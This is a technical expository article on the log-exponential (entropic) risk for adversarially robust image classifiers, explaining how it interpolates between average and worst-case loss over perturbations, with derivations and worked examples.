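# The log-exponential risk in adversarial learning: a soft maximum of losses between the average and the worst case

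## Average and worst-case loss over perturbed inputs

The log-exponential risk measures how badly a classifier does when its inputs change slightly. A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph, and a loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The loss varies with each small change someone could make to the photograph's pixels. To train a classifier or compare two of them, a researcher has to combine these losses into one number. The simplest choices are the average loss and the largest loss. The log-exponential risk, also called the entropic risk or soft maximum, lies between them. It equals (1/λ) log E[exp(λℓ)], where ℓ is the loss, E is an average over the changes, and λ sets how strongly high losses count.

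In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that imperceptible noise could make a deep network badly misclassify an image. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Most later work tests classifiers either on random changes to the input or on the worst change researchers can find. Rice, Bair and colleagues argue in *Robustness between the worst and average case* that people probably want something between the two.

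### Perturbations and their distribution

We write h for the classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) can be the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training usually uses the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

A perturbation δ is a change added to the input, so that the classifier receives x + δ. The perturbation set Δ holds all the changes under consideration, typically every δ below a fixed size:

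Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

A common Δ for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its full range. For a labelled input (x, y), ℓ(δ) is short for ℓ(h(x + δ), y).

The perturbation distribution r specifies how likely each δ is. Uniform noise on Δ is the usual default, but the mathematics doesn't require it, and the perturbations a deployed classifier will meet may be unknown. Wang, Webb and Rainforth, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, advise choosing an r that puts probability on every perturbation of concern, without trying to model the test conditions exactly. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) is more cautious and learns a deliberately pessimistic r. In both approaches r is an assumption, and every average over perturbations depends on it.

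Comparing r with some other distribution q over perturbations requires a measure of how far apart they are. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

KL(q‖r) = E_q[log(q(δ)/r(δ))]

The divergence is zero when q and r are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose q is r restricted to a region that holds 1% of r's probability. Then q is 100 times as dense as r there, and the divergence is log 100, about 4.6 (logarithms here are natural).

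### Two risks, and what "average" refers to

The two simple ways of combining the losses give two risks:

average adversarial risk = E_(x,y)[ E_{δ∼r} ℓ(δ) ]

worst-case adversarial risk = E_(x,y)[ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(δ) ]

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) presents both objectives in nearly this form. With the 0–1 loss, the inner average is the probability that a random perturbation causes an error. One minus that probability is the input's probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) credits this notion to Webb and colleagues.

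The terminology can be confusing because both risks are averages over labelled inputs. Worst-case risk averages the maximum loss over perturbations, while "average adversarial risk" averages the loss over perturbations and then over data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) can add to the confusion because it defines robustness as the average, over inputs, of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, which is an average of worst cases. Wang and colleagues call the double average the "statistically robust risk", which is arguably a better name because no adversary chooses δ when it comes from random noise.

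A small example separates the two risks. Take one labelled input and two classifiers. Classifier A has loss 0.1 on 99% of perturbations and loss 5 on the remaining 1%. Classifier B has loss 0.2 on every perturbation. A's mean loss is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.149

and its maximum is 5. For B both numbers are 0.2. Judged by the average, A is the better classifier. Judged by the worst case, B is better by a wide margin.

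If these losses are cross-entropies, A gives the correct label a probability of about 90% almost everywhere and under 1% in its bad region, while B gives it 82% throughout. In a ten-class problem, A therefore mislabels 1% of perturbations and B mislabels none, so B has the lower average 0–1 loss. A has the lower average cross-entropy only because it is slightly more confident on the perturbations that both classifiers get right.

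### The largest of n sampled losses

One way to move from the average toward the worst case is to draw several perturbations and keep the largest loss. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, study this idea for two-class problems with the 0–1 loss. Their classifier H is a weighted majority vote over many simpler ones, the kind of object for which PAC-Bayes theory supplies guarantees on unseen data. They define two quantities:

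averaged risk = Pr[ H(x + δ) ≠ y ], with one δ drawn from r

averaged-max risk = Pr[ H(x + δᵢ) ≠ y for at least one i ], with δ₁, …, δₙ drawn from r

The averaged risk is the average adversarial risk for the 0–1 loss. Viallard and colleagues call it optimistic because a single random draw can easily miss an existing adversarial example. They prove that the averaged risk is at most the averaged-max risk, which never falls as the number of draws n grows and never exceeds the worst-case risk. This is because an extra draw cannot lower the maximum, and no sample from Δ can have a higher loss than the maximum over all of Δ.

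They add, in words, that a larger n brings the averaged-max risk closer to the worst case. The ordering alone does not establish that the gap closes, but a short calculation shows when it does. If a fraction p of perturbations causes an error on some input, the chance that n independent draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, this chance is 63% at n = 100 and passes 95% at n = 299. For p = one in a million, reaching 95% takes about three million draws. The chance tends to 1 as n grows whenever p is positive.

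When p is exactly zero, it stays at zero, even if an adversary could find the error. Robey and colleagues note more generally that the limit of such sampling-based measures is the essential supremum, the smallest upper bound on the loss that holds except on a set of probability zero under r. This can be lower than the true maximum. The distinction matters less for a loss that varies continuously with δ, such as the cross-entropy of an ordinary network, provided r covers all of Δ. A high loss at one point then implies nearly as high a loss in a small region around it, and that region has positive probability.

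The same method works for real-valued losses. For classifier A, the expected largest loss among n draws is 5 − 4.9 × 0.99ⁿ. With two draws this is 0.198, just under B's 0.2. With three it is 0.246, so B has the lower loss, and with a hundred it is 3.2.

Viallard and colleagues also show that the gap between the averaged and the worst-case risk is at most the total variation distance between randomly perturbed examples and worst-perturbed ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. For a finite set of inputs and uniform noise, the bound is uninformative. The worst perturbation of each input is a single point, which uniform noise has zero probability of producing, so the distance is 1, its maximum.

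The bound becomes useful if r already favors harmful perturbations, as it does in the experiments. These sample from r by running projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and then pulls it back into Δ, and adding a little uniform noise to the result. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a model trained against this noisy attack had an averaged risk of 0.021 and an adversarial risk, estimated with plain PGD, of 0.028. For an undefended model, the averaged risk was higher than the estimated adversarial risk (0.263 against 0.245). This can happen because PGD only approximates the maximum, whereas an exact maximum over the same perturbations could not be lower than the average.

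### Rare failures in an average

The usual criticism of average loss is that a classifier can have a low average and still fail badly on some perturbations. The region where classifier A fails adds 0.05 to its mean loss. If that region shrank to a millionth of the perturbations, it would add only 0.000005, but an attacker who knew where it was could do as much damage as before.

High-dimensional geometry makes such small regions common. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance t from an image. An attacker who moves straight toward the boundary needs a perturbation of length t to reach it. A random direction in d dimensions points mostly along the boundary, so a random perturbation typically needs a length of about √d × t. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves bounds relating robustness to random perturbations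 and robustness to adversarial ones, and extends them to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Empirical findings are consistent with this. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that the boundary lies far from typical data along most random cross-sections, and that random noise needs a very large variance to fool most practical networks.

Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and measured 94.38% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 91.31% on randomly perturbed images and to 1.25% under a PGD attack with the same limit on perturbation size. Averaging over random noise alone would therefore have shown a drop in accuracy of only about three points.

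Training on random noise does not fix this. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, reports that a network trained on uniform noise kept its correct label on 99.12% of random perturbations of radius 0.03 but had zero accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

### The price of the worst case

Minimizing the largest loss addresses that failure directly, but it requires finding the largest loss. For a deep network, ℓ(δ) has many local peaks, and no practical method is guaranteed to find the highest. Viallard and colleagues call the exact problem intractable for their majority votes as well. Adversarial training, the standard method for lowering worst-case risk, instead trains the network on perturbations found by an attack such as PGD. The loss at these perturbations is a lower bound on the true maximum. Finding them is also slow. In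 the *PRBench* runs on CIFAR-10, an epoch of PGD training took 30 seconds, against 3 for ordinary training or training on noise. The average takes far less computation to estimate because one random perturbation per input gives an unbiased estimate, which Wang and colleagues found was often accurate enough in practice.

A maximum also ignores every loss except the largest. A classifier with loss 5 on every perturbation has the same worst-case risk as A, although A does well on 99% of them. Wang and colleagues give a medical example in which scanners in different hospitals add random noise to their images. One network withstands every perturbation on 80% of patients but often fails under ordinary noise on the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is fully robust for far fewer patients. The first network has the lower worst-case risk, but most hospitals would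 be better off with the second. Rice and colleagues point out that the maximum is not meaningful for Gaussian noise, because the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from the input.

The most common complaint about adversarial training is that it lowers clean accuracy. *PRBench* reports 94.85% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images for ordinary training and 83.83% for PGD training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones, finds clean accuracies of 82–94% among robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit, and a substantial penalty remains when the architectures match. However, when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation, some robust CIFAR-10 models equal or beat the ordinary reference.

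The cause of the conflict is less settled. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts two explanations from earlier work. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for certain data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that help predict the label but change easily under small perturbations.

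Adversarial training can improve worst-case robustness without reducing average robustness. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained network kept its correct label on 99.63% of random perturbations at radius 0.03, slightly more than the network trained on noise. But that percentage covers only images the network labels correctly without noise, and the noise-trained network labels many more of them correctly. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all images, ignoring any that noise happens to correct: about 93% for noise training and 84% for PGD training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy is 0% for noise training and 46.34% for PGD training, so the average and worst case disagree about which network is better, as they did for A and B. This disagreement depends on r. At radius 0.12, the same multiplication gives about 66% for noise training and 80% for PGD training, so the PGD-trained network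 has the lower average error as well.

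## What the log-exponential risk measures

The log-exponential risk gives classifier A's rare loss of 5 more influence than the average does and less than the maximum does. For one labelled input it equals

R_λ = (1/λ) log E_r[exp(λℓ(δ))], with λ > 0

The risk of the classifier is the average of R_λ over labelled inputs.

### From losses to exponentials and back

Take classifier A with λ = 1. Exponentiating turns the loss of 0.1 into 1.105 and the loss of 5 into 148.4. A gap of 4.9 between two losses has become a ratio of about 134 between two exponentials. Their average under r is

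0.99 × 1.105 + 0.01 × 148.4 = 2.578

More than half of this total comes from 1% of the perturbations. Dividing the total's logarithm by λ = 1 gives A a risk of 0.947, which is between its mean loss of 0.149 and its maximum loss of 5. Classifier B has a loss of 0.2 on every perturbation, so its risk is 0.2 and it is the better classifier at this λ.

The intermediate figure of 2.578 becomes a loss, comparable with 0.149 and 5, only after the logarithm undoes the exponential and the division undoes the multiplication by λ. If every perturbation has loss c, then R_λ = c for every λ. In general, R_λ is the constant loss that would be exactly as bad as the varying one if badness grew like exp(λℓ). Economists call this a certainty equivalent.

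Because λℓ must be a pure number, the temperature η = 1/λ has the same units as the loss. A tilt λ that suits one loss function may therefore not suit another. For example, if every loss doubles, λ must be halved to keep the same weighting.

Adding a constant c to every loss adds c to R_λ, and programs use this property to avoid overflow. With λ = 100, a loss of 8 requires computing exp(800), which is too large for standard double-precision arithmetic. Programs therefore subtract the largest sampled loss from every loss before exponentiating and add it back at the end.

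### An adversary who pays for departing from r

The same number has a second description, which explains why this particular formula keeps turning up in work on robustness:

R_λ = sup over q of { E_q[ℓ] − (1/λ) KL(q‖r) }

Here q ranges over all probability distributions on perturbations, and "sup" (supremum) means the least upper bound. R_λ can be read as the best score available to an adversary who chooses q. The score is the expected loss under q minus a penalty for moving away from r, equal to 1/λ per unit of KL divergence.

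The proof takes a few lines and follows the one in *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025). It starts by defining the tilted distribution

q_λ(δ) = r(δ) exp(λℓ(δ)) / E_r[exp(λℓ)]

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one, and its logarithm is λR_λ. For any q with finite KL(q‖r), the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖q_λ) = E_q[log(q/r)] − λE_q[ℓ] + log E_r[exp(λℓ)] = KL(q‖r) − λE_q[ℓ] + λR_λ

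Dividing by λ and rearranging,

E_q[ℓ] − (1/λ) KL(q‖r) = R_λ − (1/λ) KL(q‖q_λ)

The left side is the adversary's net result. A KL divergence is never negative, so this result cannot exceed R_λ, and it equals R_λ only when q = q_λ. This proves the identity and shows that the tilted distribution is the adversary's unique best choice. A q with infinite KL(q‖r) cannot be optimal because its penalty is infinite.

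The table lists some of the adversary's options against classifier A at λ = 1. Each q keeps the proportions of r within the good region and within the bad region, and changes only the bad region's total probability.

| Probability of the bad region under q | Expected loss | KL(q‖r) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (q = r) | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 1.080 | 0.429 | 0.651 |
| 57.6% (q = q₁) | 2.921 | 1.974 | 0.947 |
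| 100% | 5 | 4.605 | 0.395 |

Shifting entirely to the bad region yields the highest loss, but the added penalty outweighs the extra loss. The best compromise gives a net value of 0.947, which equals the R₁ computed directly above.

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits the identity to Donsker and Varadhan (1975) and gives its conditions: E_r[exp(λℓ)] must be finite, and q_λ attains the supremum if E_r[|ℓ| exp(λℓ)] is also finite. A bounded loss meets both conditions, but an unbounded loss can violate them. For example, if the loss is δ² in one dimension and r is Gaussian with variance σ², then R_λ is infinite for λ ≥ 1/(2σ²), although the average loss is σ².

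Some descriptions of the adversary are slightly off. Ramezani and Englard (2025), in *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching*, state the identity correctly, but then describe R_λ as the worst expected loss over "KL bounded reweightings". The identity has a price on KL divergence and no bound. A bound leads to a related but different formula, which *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states for a distribution over training environments. For perturbations it reads

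sup { E_q[ℓ] : KL(q‖r) ≤ b } = inf over λ > 0 of { R_λ + b/λ }

Now the adversary has a budget b, and λ adjusts until the adversary has used all of it. For classifier A with b = 1.974, the best λ is 1 and the value is 0.947 + 1.974 = 2.921, which is the expected loss under q₁ with no penalty deducted. When λ is fixed instead, the amount the adversary uses varies from input to input. It uses 1.974 against A but nothing against B, because B's loss is constant and no distribution can raise it.

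The adversary also cannot shift weight from one input to another, because R_λ takes the logarithm before averaging over the data. Suppose one input has loss 0.1 under every perturbation and another has loss 5 under every perturbation. Averaging R_λ over the two gives 2.55, the ordinary mean. Pooling all the losses inside a single logarithm gives 4.31 at λ = 1, because pooling also gives more weight to the harder input. Ramezani and Englard use Jensen's inequality to prove, for their own problem of training a generative model, that the pooled version is never smaller than the average of separate logarithms.

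Researchers disagree about whether an adversary should be able to reweight inputs. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, argue that adversarial training works better when the adversary both perturbs training examples and reweights them. They report that adding reweighting to existing methods improved performance under AutoAttack by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. Those methods train against worst-case perturbations, so the results don't show how reweighting would compare with R_λ.

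### The tilted distribution and the gradient

Under q_λ, the relative density of two perturbations changes by a factor that depends only on the difference between their losses:

q_λ(δ₁)/q_λ(δ₂) = [r(δ₁)/r(δ₂)] × exp(λ(ℓ(δ₁) − ℓ(δ₂)))

The construction is much older than adversarial training and has several names. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) calls it exponential tilting or the Esscher transform, and *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* calls it the Gibbs tilt.

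Training needs the gradient of R_λ with respect to the classifier's parameters θ. If the loss is regular enough to allow differentiation inside the expectation, the chain rule gives

∇R_λ = (1/λ) × E_r[λ exp(λℓ) ∇ℓ] / E_r[exp(λℓ)] = E_{q_λ}[∇ℓ]

So the gradient of the risk is the average gradient of the loss, with perturbations drawn from q_λ instead of r. For classifier A at λ = 1, the bad region has 57.6% of the weight in this average, compared with 1% in the gradient of the average loss.

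The gradient has no term for the change in q_λ as θ changes. By the variational identity, q_λ already maximizes the adversary's net result, so a small shift in q_λ has no first-order effect on that result. This is an instance of Danskin's theorem. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) uses the theorem to derive the gradient for a wider family of penalties.

### Worst-case training with an entropic penalty

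Wang, Gao and Xie start with an adversary and derive the formula from it, rather than reading an adversary into the variational identity afterward. They begin with distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the worst distribution of data within some distance of the observed one.

The relevant distance is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If a distribution is thought of as piles of sand, this is the smallest d such that the sand can be rearranged into the other distribution with no grain moving farther than d, except for a set of probability zero. The more familiar 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance moved. If all the sand sits at 0 and 1% of it moves to 10, the 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.1 and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 10.

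Let P̂ be the distribution of the training data. Worst-case adversarial risk with perturbations of length at most ε then equals

sup { E_P[ℓ] : W_∞(P, P̂) ≤ ε }

where ℓ is now the loss on an example drawn from P. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) has a version as well. The argument is short. Moving every input to the worst point in its own ball produces an allowed P whose expected loss is the worst-case risk. No allowed P can do better, because each input has to land somewhere in its ball, where the loss is at most the maximum.

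For classification, the distance also has to prevent the adversary from changing labels, since relabeling a cat as a dog would otherwise be the easiest way to raise the loss. *Adversarial flows* (2024) uses a transport distance that is infinite whenever a label changes.

Wang, Gao and Xie keep the limit on movement and add a penalty. They describe the adversary's plan by a joint distribution γ of original and perturbed examples. A reference plan γ₀ draws an example from the data and then moves it to a uniformly random point in its ball. With an entropic penalty, the adversary solves

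sup over γ of { E_γ[ℓ] − η KL(γ‖γ₀) }

Both plans use the same original examples, so they differ only in what they do to each one. The divergence KL(γ‖γ₀) is therefore the average, over examples, of the divergence between the adversary's perturbation distribution and the uniform one. The whole problem splits into a separate problem for each example:

sup over q of { E_q[ℓ] − η KL(q‖r) }

This is the variational identity with η = 1/λ. Each example contributes R_λ, and the average over the data is the log-exponential risk.

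The theorem also covers other divergences, but it adds a number μ to minimize over for each example. For KL divergence this minimization has a closed-form solution. The best μ is η log E_r[exp(ℓ/η)], which equals R_λ.

Without the penalty, a worst-case plan moves each input to a single worst point. The penalty rules this out, because a distribution concentrated on one point has infinite KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The best plan then spreads each input over its entire ball, with density proportional to exp(ℓ/η).

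Wang, Gao and Xie illustrate this with a small neural network whose loss has many local peaks on the interval from −5 to 5. With a large η, the worst-case distribution is almost uniform. With a small η, it concentrates near the highest losses, at the right end of the interval, but still has some density at every point.

They suggest that the spread-out distribution suits attacks that amount to adding continuous noise. That seems right for noise, but an attacker who can compute the network's gradients has no reason to randomize over the whole ball. Against that attacker, R_λ is justified only as a usable approximation to the maximum.

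### The route through Sinkhorn distance

In an earlier paper, Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the same authors reached a log-exponential formula from a different constraint. The Sinkhorn distance between two distributions is the smallest value, over all transport plans, of

average transport cost + τ × KL(plan ‖ independent plan)

The independent plan draws the starting point from the data and the destination from a fixed reference measure, without regard to the starting point. The parameter τ sets the strength of the entropic term. (The paper writes ε for τ and λ for the multiplier κ below.)

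The adversary may choose any distribution within a given Sinkhorn distance of the data. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier κ for this constraint and applying the variational identity to each example gives the dual problem

inf over κ ≥ 0 of { κρ̄ + E_x[ κτ log E_{z∼Q_x} exp(ℓ(z)/(κτ)) ] }

where Q_x is a distribution of perturbed inputs z around x, ℓ(z) is the loss at z, and ρ̄ is the allowed distance after a constant adjustment. The expression inside E_x[ ] is R_λ with λ = 1/(κτ).

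Unlike the uniform distribution above, the reference distribution Q_x has density proportional to exp(−c(x, z)/τ) relative to the reference measure, where c(x, z) is the cost of moving x to z. If c is half the squared distance and the reference measure is ordinary volume, Q_x is a Gaussian centered at x with variance τ in each coordinate, so large perturbations are improbable but still possible.

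The researcher also no longer fixes the tilt in advance. Instead, the researcher fixes τ and the allowed distance, and minimizing over κ then determines a single λ for the whole dataset. The best κ can change as the classifier changes during training. If ρ̄ = 0, the adversary cannot depart from Q_x, so the worst-case loss is the average loss under this noise.

A linear loss shows how much the multiplier matters. Suppose the loss at x + δ is the loss at x plus a·δ, for some fixed slope vector a. Under Gaussian noise of variance τ, a fixed tilt gives

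R_λ = ℓ(0) + λτ‖a‖²/2

Minimizing over κ in the Sinkhorn problem gives, for one input,

ℓ(0) + √(2ρ̄) × ‖a‖

while the worst case over a ball of radius ε is ℓ(0) + ε‖a‖. Optimizing the multiplier therefore turns a penalty on the squared slope into a penalty on the slope itself, which is also what worst-case training has. With a fixed λ, doubling the slope quadruples the penalty.

### Reasons for using it, and a test of the computational one

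The main computational argument for R_λ is that it replaces the search for the highest of many local peaks with an expectation. Wang, Gao and Xie cite a proof by Sinha and colleagues that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a standard piecewise-linear unit. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size. Estimating an expectation under r requires only random draws.

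R_λ is also smooth wherever the loss is. The maximum has a kink where two perturbations tie for the highest loss, so a tiny change in θ can switch the training gradient from one to the other. The weights under q_λ shift gradually, so near a tie both perturbations influence training, as do others whose losses are almost as high.

This may remove only part of the computational difficulty. Random draws from r take little computation, but they can miss the perturbations that dominate R_λ. For classifier A, ten draws all miss the bad region 90% of the time, although at λ = 1 that region carries most of the tilted weight. Drawing from q_λ directly would target these perturbations, but like maximization, it can be hard because the high-loss regions may be small and far apart.

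*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) encounters this problem with a closely related distribution, whose density is proportional to the loss itself. The paper says it is unclear how to sample from this distribution in practice, then derives a Langevin sampler. Langevin methods repeatedly follow the gradient, much as PGD does, but add random noise at each step so that the search can leave a local peak.

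Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea with an energy equal to c₁ times the squared distance from the original image minus c₂ times the cross-entropy. An exact sampler would draw images with probability proportional to exp(−energy). Apart from the limits on pixel values, this distribution is q_λ with λ = c₂ and Gaussian noise as r. Their algorithm takes a finite number of steps and has separate settings for the step size, the noise and the clipping of large gradients, so its samples may not follow the distribution closely.

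*On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (He and Zhang, 2025) studies algorithms that can query the log-density and its gradient at any point. It proves that for smooth distributions that may have many peaks, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the dimension. The proof places some extra probability in one of exponentially many small balls, and an algorithm has to check almost all of them to find it.

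Sampling can still be much easier than maximizing. In *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018) consider functions that are well behaved outside a bounded region and may have many peaks inside it. If the region is small and the function smooth enough, Langevin sampling needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the dimension, while any optimization method needs exponentially many steps on the hardest functions.

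But this advantage depends on the tilt λ, which multiplies the loss's contribution to the curvature of the log-density. In Ma and colleagues' bound, the number of Langevin steps grows exponentially with that curvature. They also consider finding the optimum by sampling at a very large λ. For some functions, a sample comes within a fixed distance of the optimal value only if λ grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, and their bound then grows exponentially with the dimension. R_λ with a moderate tilt is easier to compute than the worst case largely because it is a different, less demanding quantity.

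These theorems concern the hardest functions in a class, and the loss of a trained network may be far easier to handle. The NP-hardness of finding the worst perturbation is also a worst-case result, so it would be unfair to count worst-case complexity against maximization but not against sampling. Wang, Gao and Xie avoid sampling from q_λ by drawing perturbations uniformly and weighting them by exp(ℓ/η), so the difficulty becomes the number of draws needed.

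## How the temperature moves the risk from average to worst case

As λ increases from zero, R_λ moves from the mean loss over perturbations toward the largest loss, and it never decreases. How far it has moved at a given λ depends on the classifier, the scale of the loss and often the number of pixels. We assume from here on that the loss is bounded, so every expectation is finite.

### The two limits and the path between them

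The proofs are shortest in terms of the cumulant generating function of the loss:

K(λ) = log E_r[exp(λℓ)] = λR_λ

Its derivative is the expected loss under the tilted distribution:

K′(λ) = E_r[ℓ exp(λℓ)] / E_r[exp(λℓ)] = E_{q_λ}[ℓ]

Since K(0) = log 1 = 0, R_λ equals (K(λ) − K(0))/λ. As λ goes to zero, this ratio tends to K′(0). At λ = 0, q_λ equals r, so the limit is the mean loss under r.

For the other limit, let M be the maximum loss. The average of exp(λℓ) cannot exceed exp(λM), so R_λ is at most M. For a lower bound, suppose that perturbations with a loss of at least M − t have probability p under r. They alone contribute at least p exp(λ(M − t)) to the expectation. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

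M − t − (1/λ) log(1/p) ≤ R_λ ≤ M

For any fixed t, the logarithmic term vanishes as λ grows. Since t can be arbitrarily small, R_λ tends to M, provided r gives positive probability to losses within every positive distance of M.

In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023) state both limits for a loss tilted over training examples instead of perturbations, and note that the limits already appeared in earlier work on entropic risk. They also allow a negative tilt, which moves the risk toward the smallest loss. This can help a model ignore mislabeled examples, but the loss under the most favorable perturbation is of little use for measuring robustness.

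To see that R_λ never falls, differentiate K(λ)/λ:

dR_λ/dλ = (λE_{q_λ}[ℓ] − K(λ)) / λ²

By the definition of the tilted distribution, log(q_λ/r) = λℓ − K(λ). The numerator is the expectation of this under q_λ, which is a KL divergence. Therefore

dR_λ/dλ = KL(q_λ‖r) / λ²

This is zero only if the loss is constant under r, as it is for classifier B. Li and colleagues prove that the tilted loss rises with the tilt, but they assume that the loss comes from a generalized linear model, a class that includes linear and logistic regression. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, so the result also holds for neural networks.

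The formula is simpler in terms of temperature:

dR_λ/dη = −KL(q_λ‖r)

In the variational identity, an adversary that chooses the distribution q_λ incurs a penalty of η times KL(q_λ‖r). A small decrease in η therefore reduces the penalty for choosing q_λ by KL(q_λ‖r) times that decrease.

Integrating K′ from 0 to λ gives one more useful expression:

R_λ = (1/λ) ∫₀^λ E_{q_s}[ℓ] ds

So R_λ is an average of the expected losses under all tilts from 0 to λ. It is lower than the expected loss at λ because the average includes weaker tilts.

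### Classifiers A and B at different temperatures

Classifier A's loss, usually 0.1 and rarely 5, has a mean of 0.149 and a variance of 0.99 × 0.01 × 4.9², or about 0.238. The next subsection explains the approximation in the table's fourth column.

| λ | η | R_λ for A | Mean + (λ/2) × variance | Probability of A's bad region under q_λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.163 | 0.161 | 1.6% |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 3.7% |
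| 0.5 | 2 | 0.301 | 0.208 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.268 | 57.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.700 | 0.387 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.539 | 1.337 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.954 | 12.034 | over 99.9% |

Classifier B has a risk of 0.2 at every λ. A has a lower risk than B only when λ is below about 0.27. At that value, A's bad region still has less than 4% of the tilted probability, but its loss of 5 is so much larger than 0.2 that this small share raises A's risk to B's.

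Most of the change in A's risk happens between λ = 0.5 and λ = 10. The two regions have equal tilted weight when exp(4.9λ) = 99, or λ ≈ 0.94. Making the bad region rarer raises this value only logarithmically. If the region held a millionth of the perturbations instead of a hundredth, the failure would be 10,000 times rarer, but the preference would switch from A to B at λ ≈ 2.6, only about ten times the λ at which it switches now.

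In the row for λ = 2, the bad region already has 99.5% of the weight in the gradient and the expected loss under q_λ is 4.97, but R_λ is only 2.70. Training on A at λ = 2 would therefore be close to worst-case training, even though R_λ is far from the worst-case loss of 5. As λ grows further, R_λ approaches 5 slowly. Once the bad region has nearly all the weight, the gap is almost exactly log(100)/λ, so reducing it to 0.1 takes λ ≈ 46.

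The same λ can put different inputs at different points between average and worst case. A dataset's log-exponential risk is the average of many such curves, some as flat as B's.

### The variance penalty at high temperature

For small λ, the risk is approximately the mean plus a multiple of the variance:

R_λ = E_r[ℓ] + (λ/2) Var_r(ℓ) + terms of order λ²

This follows from expanding K around λ = 0. The second derivative K″(λ) is the variance of the loss under q_λ, which at λ = 0 is the variance under r. Hence K(λ) is λE_r[ℓ] + (λ²/2)Var_r(ℓ) plus terms of order λ³, and dividing by λ gives the result. Li and colleagues describe the penalty for a small tilt t as t times the variance, but the exact factor is t/2.

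The variance enters because the exponential curves upward. If two equally likely losses start equal, and one rises by the same amount as the other falls, the average loss stays the same but the average exponential goes up. For small λ this increase is roughly proportional to the square of that amount, and the average squared deviation from the mean is the variance.

For A, the approximation is good at λ = 0.1 and poor at λ = 1. The expansion requires λ times the spread of the losses to be small, and A's losses are 4.9 apart. The approximation would put the switch between A and B at λ = 0.43 instead of 0.27. At λ = 100, the approximation gives A a risk of 12, more than twice its largest possible loss.

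A variance also penalizes unusually low losses, which R_λ does not. Suppose a classifier has loss 5 on every perturbation, and an improvement lowers the loss to 0.1 on 1% of them. At λ = 1, R_λ falls from 5 to 4.990, but the approximation rises to 5.070 because the improvement increases the variance. R_λ never rises when some losses fall and none rise.

There is also an exact expression for the excess over the mean, which Li and colleagues give for training examples. For perturbations it is

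R_λ − E_r[ℓ] = (1/λ) KL(r‖q_λ)

The divergence here is KL(r‖q_λ), the reverse of the KL(q_λ‖r) in the derivative. For A at λ = 1, KL(r‖q_λ) is 0.798 and KL(q_λ‖r) is 1.974. When λ is small, both are close to (λ²/2)Var_r(ℓ).

Minimizing a tilted loss also changes the model, and therefore its losses. For generalized linear models, Li and colleagues prove that raising the tilt slightly above zero lowers the variance of the losses across training examples at the best parameters. By analogy, one would expect a small λ in R_λ to even out the losses across perturbations of the same input, but the theorem does not establish this for a neural network.

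### Rescaling the loss

Halving λ when every loss doubles keeps the weighting the same. This is one case of a general identity. If R_λ[ℓ] is the risk computed from the loss ℓ, then for any positive constant c

R_λ[cℓ] = (1/λ) log E_r[exp(λcℓ)] = c R_{cλ}[ℓ]

For example, a cross-entropy measured in bits is 1.44 times the same cross-entropy measured with natural logarithms (in nats), so a tilt of 1 applied to the loss in bits weights perturbations the same way as a tilt of 1.44 applied to the loss in nats.

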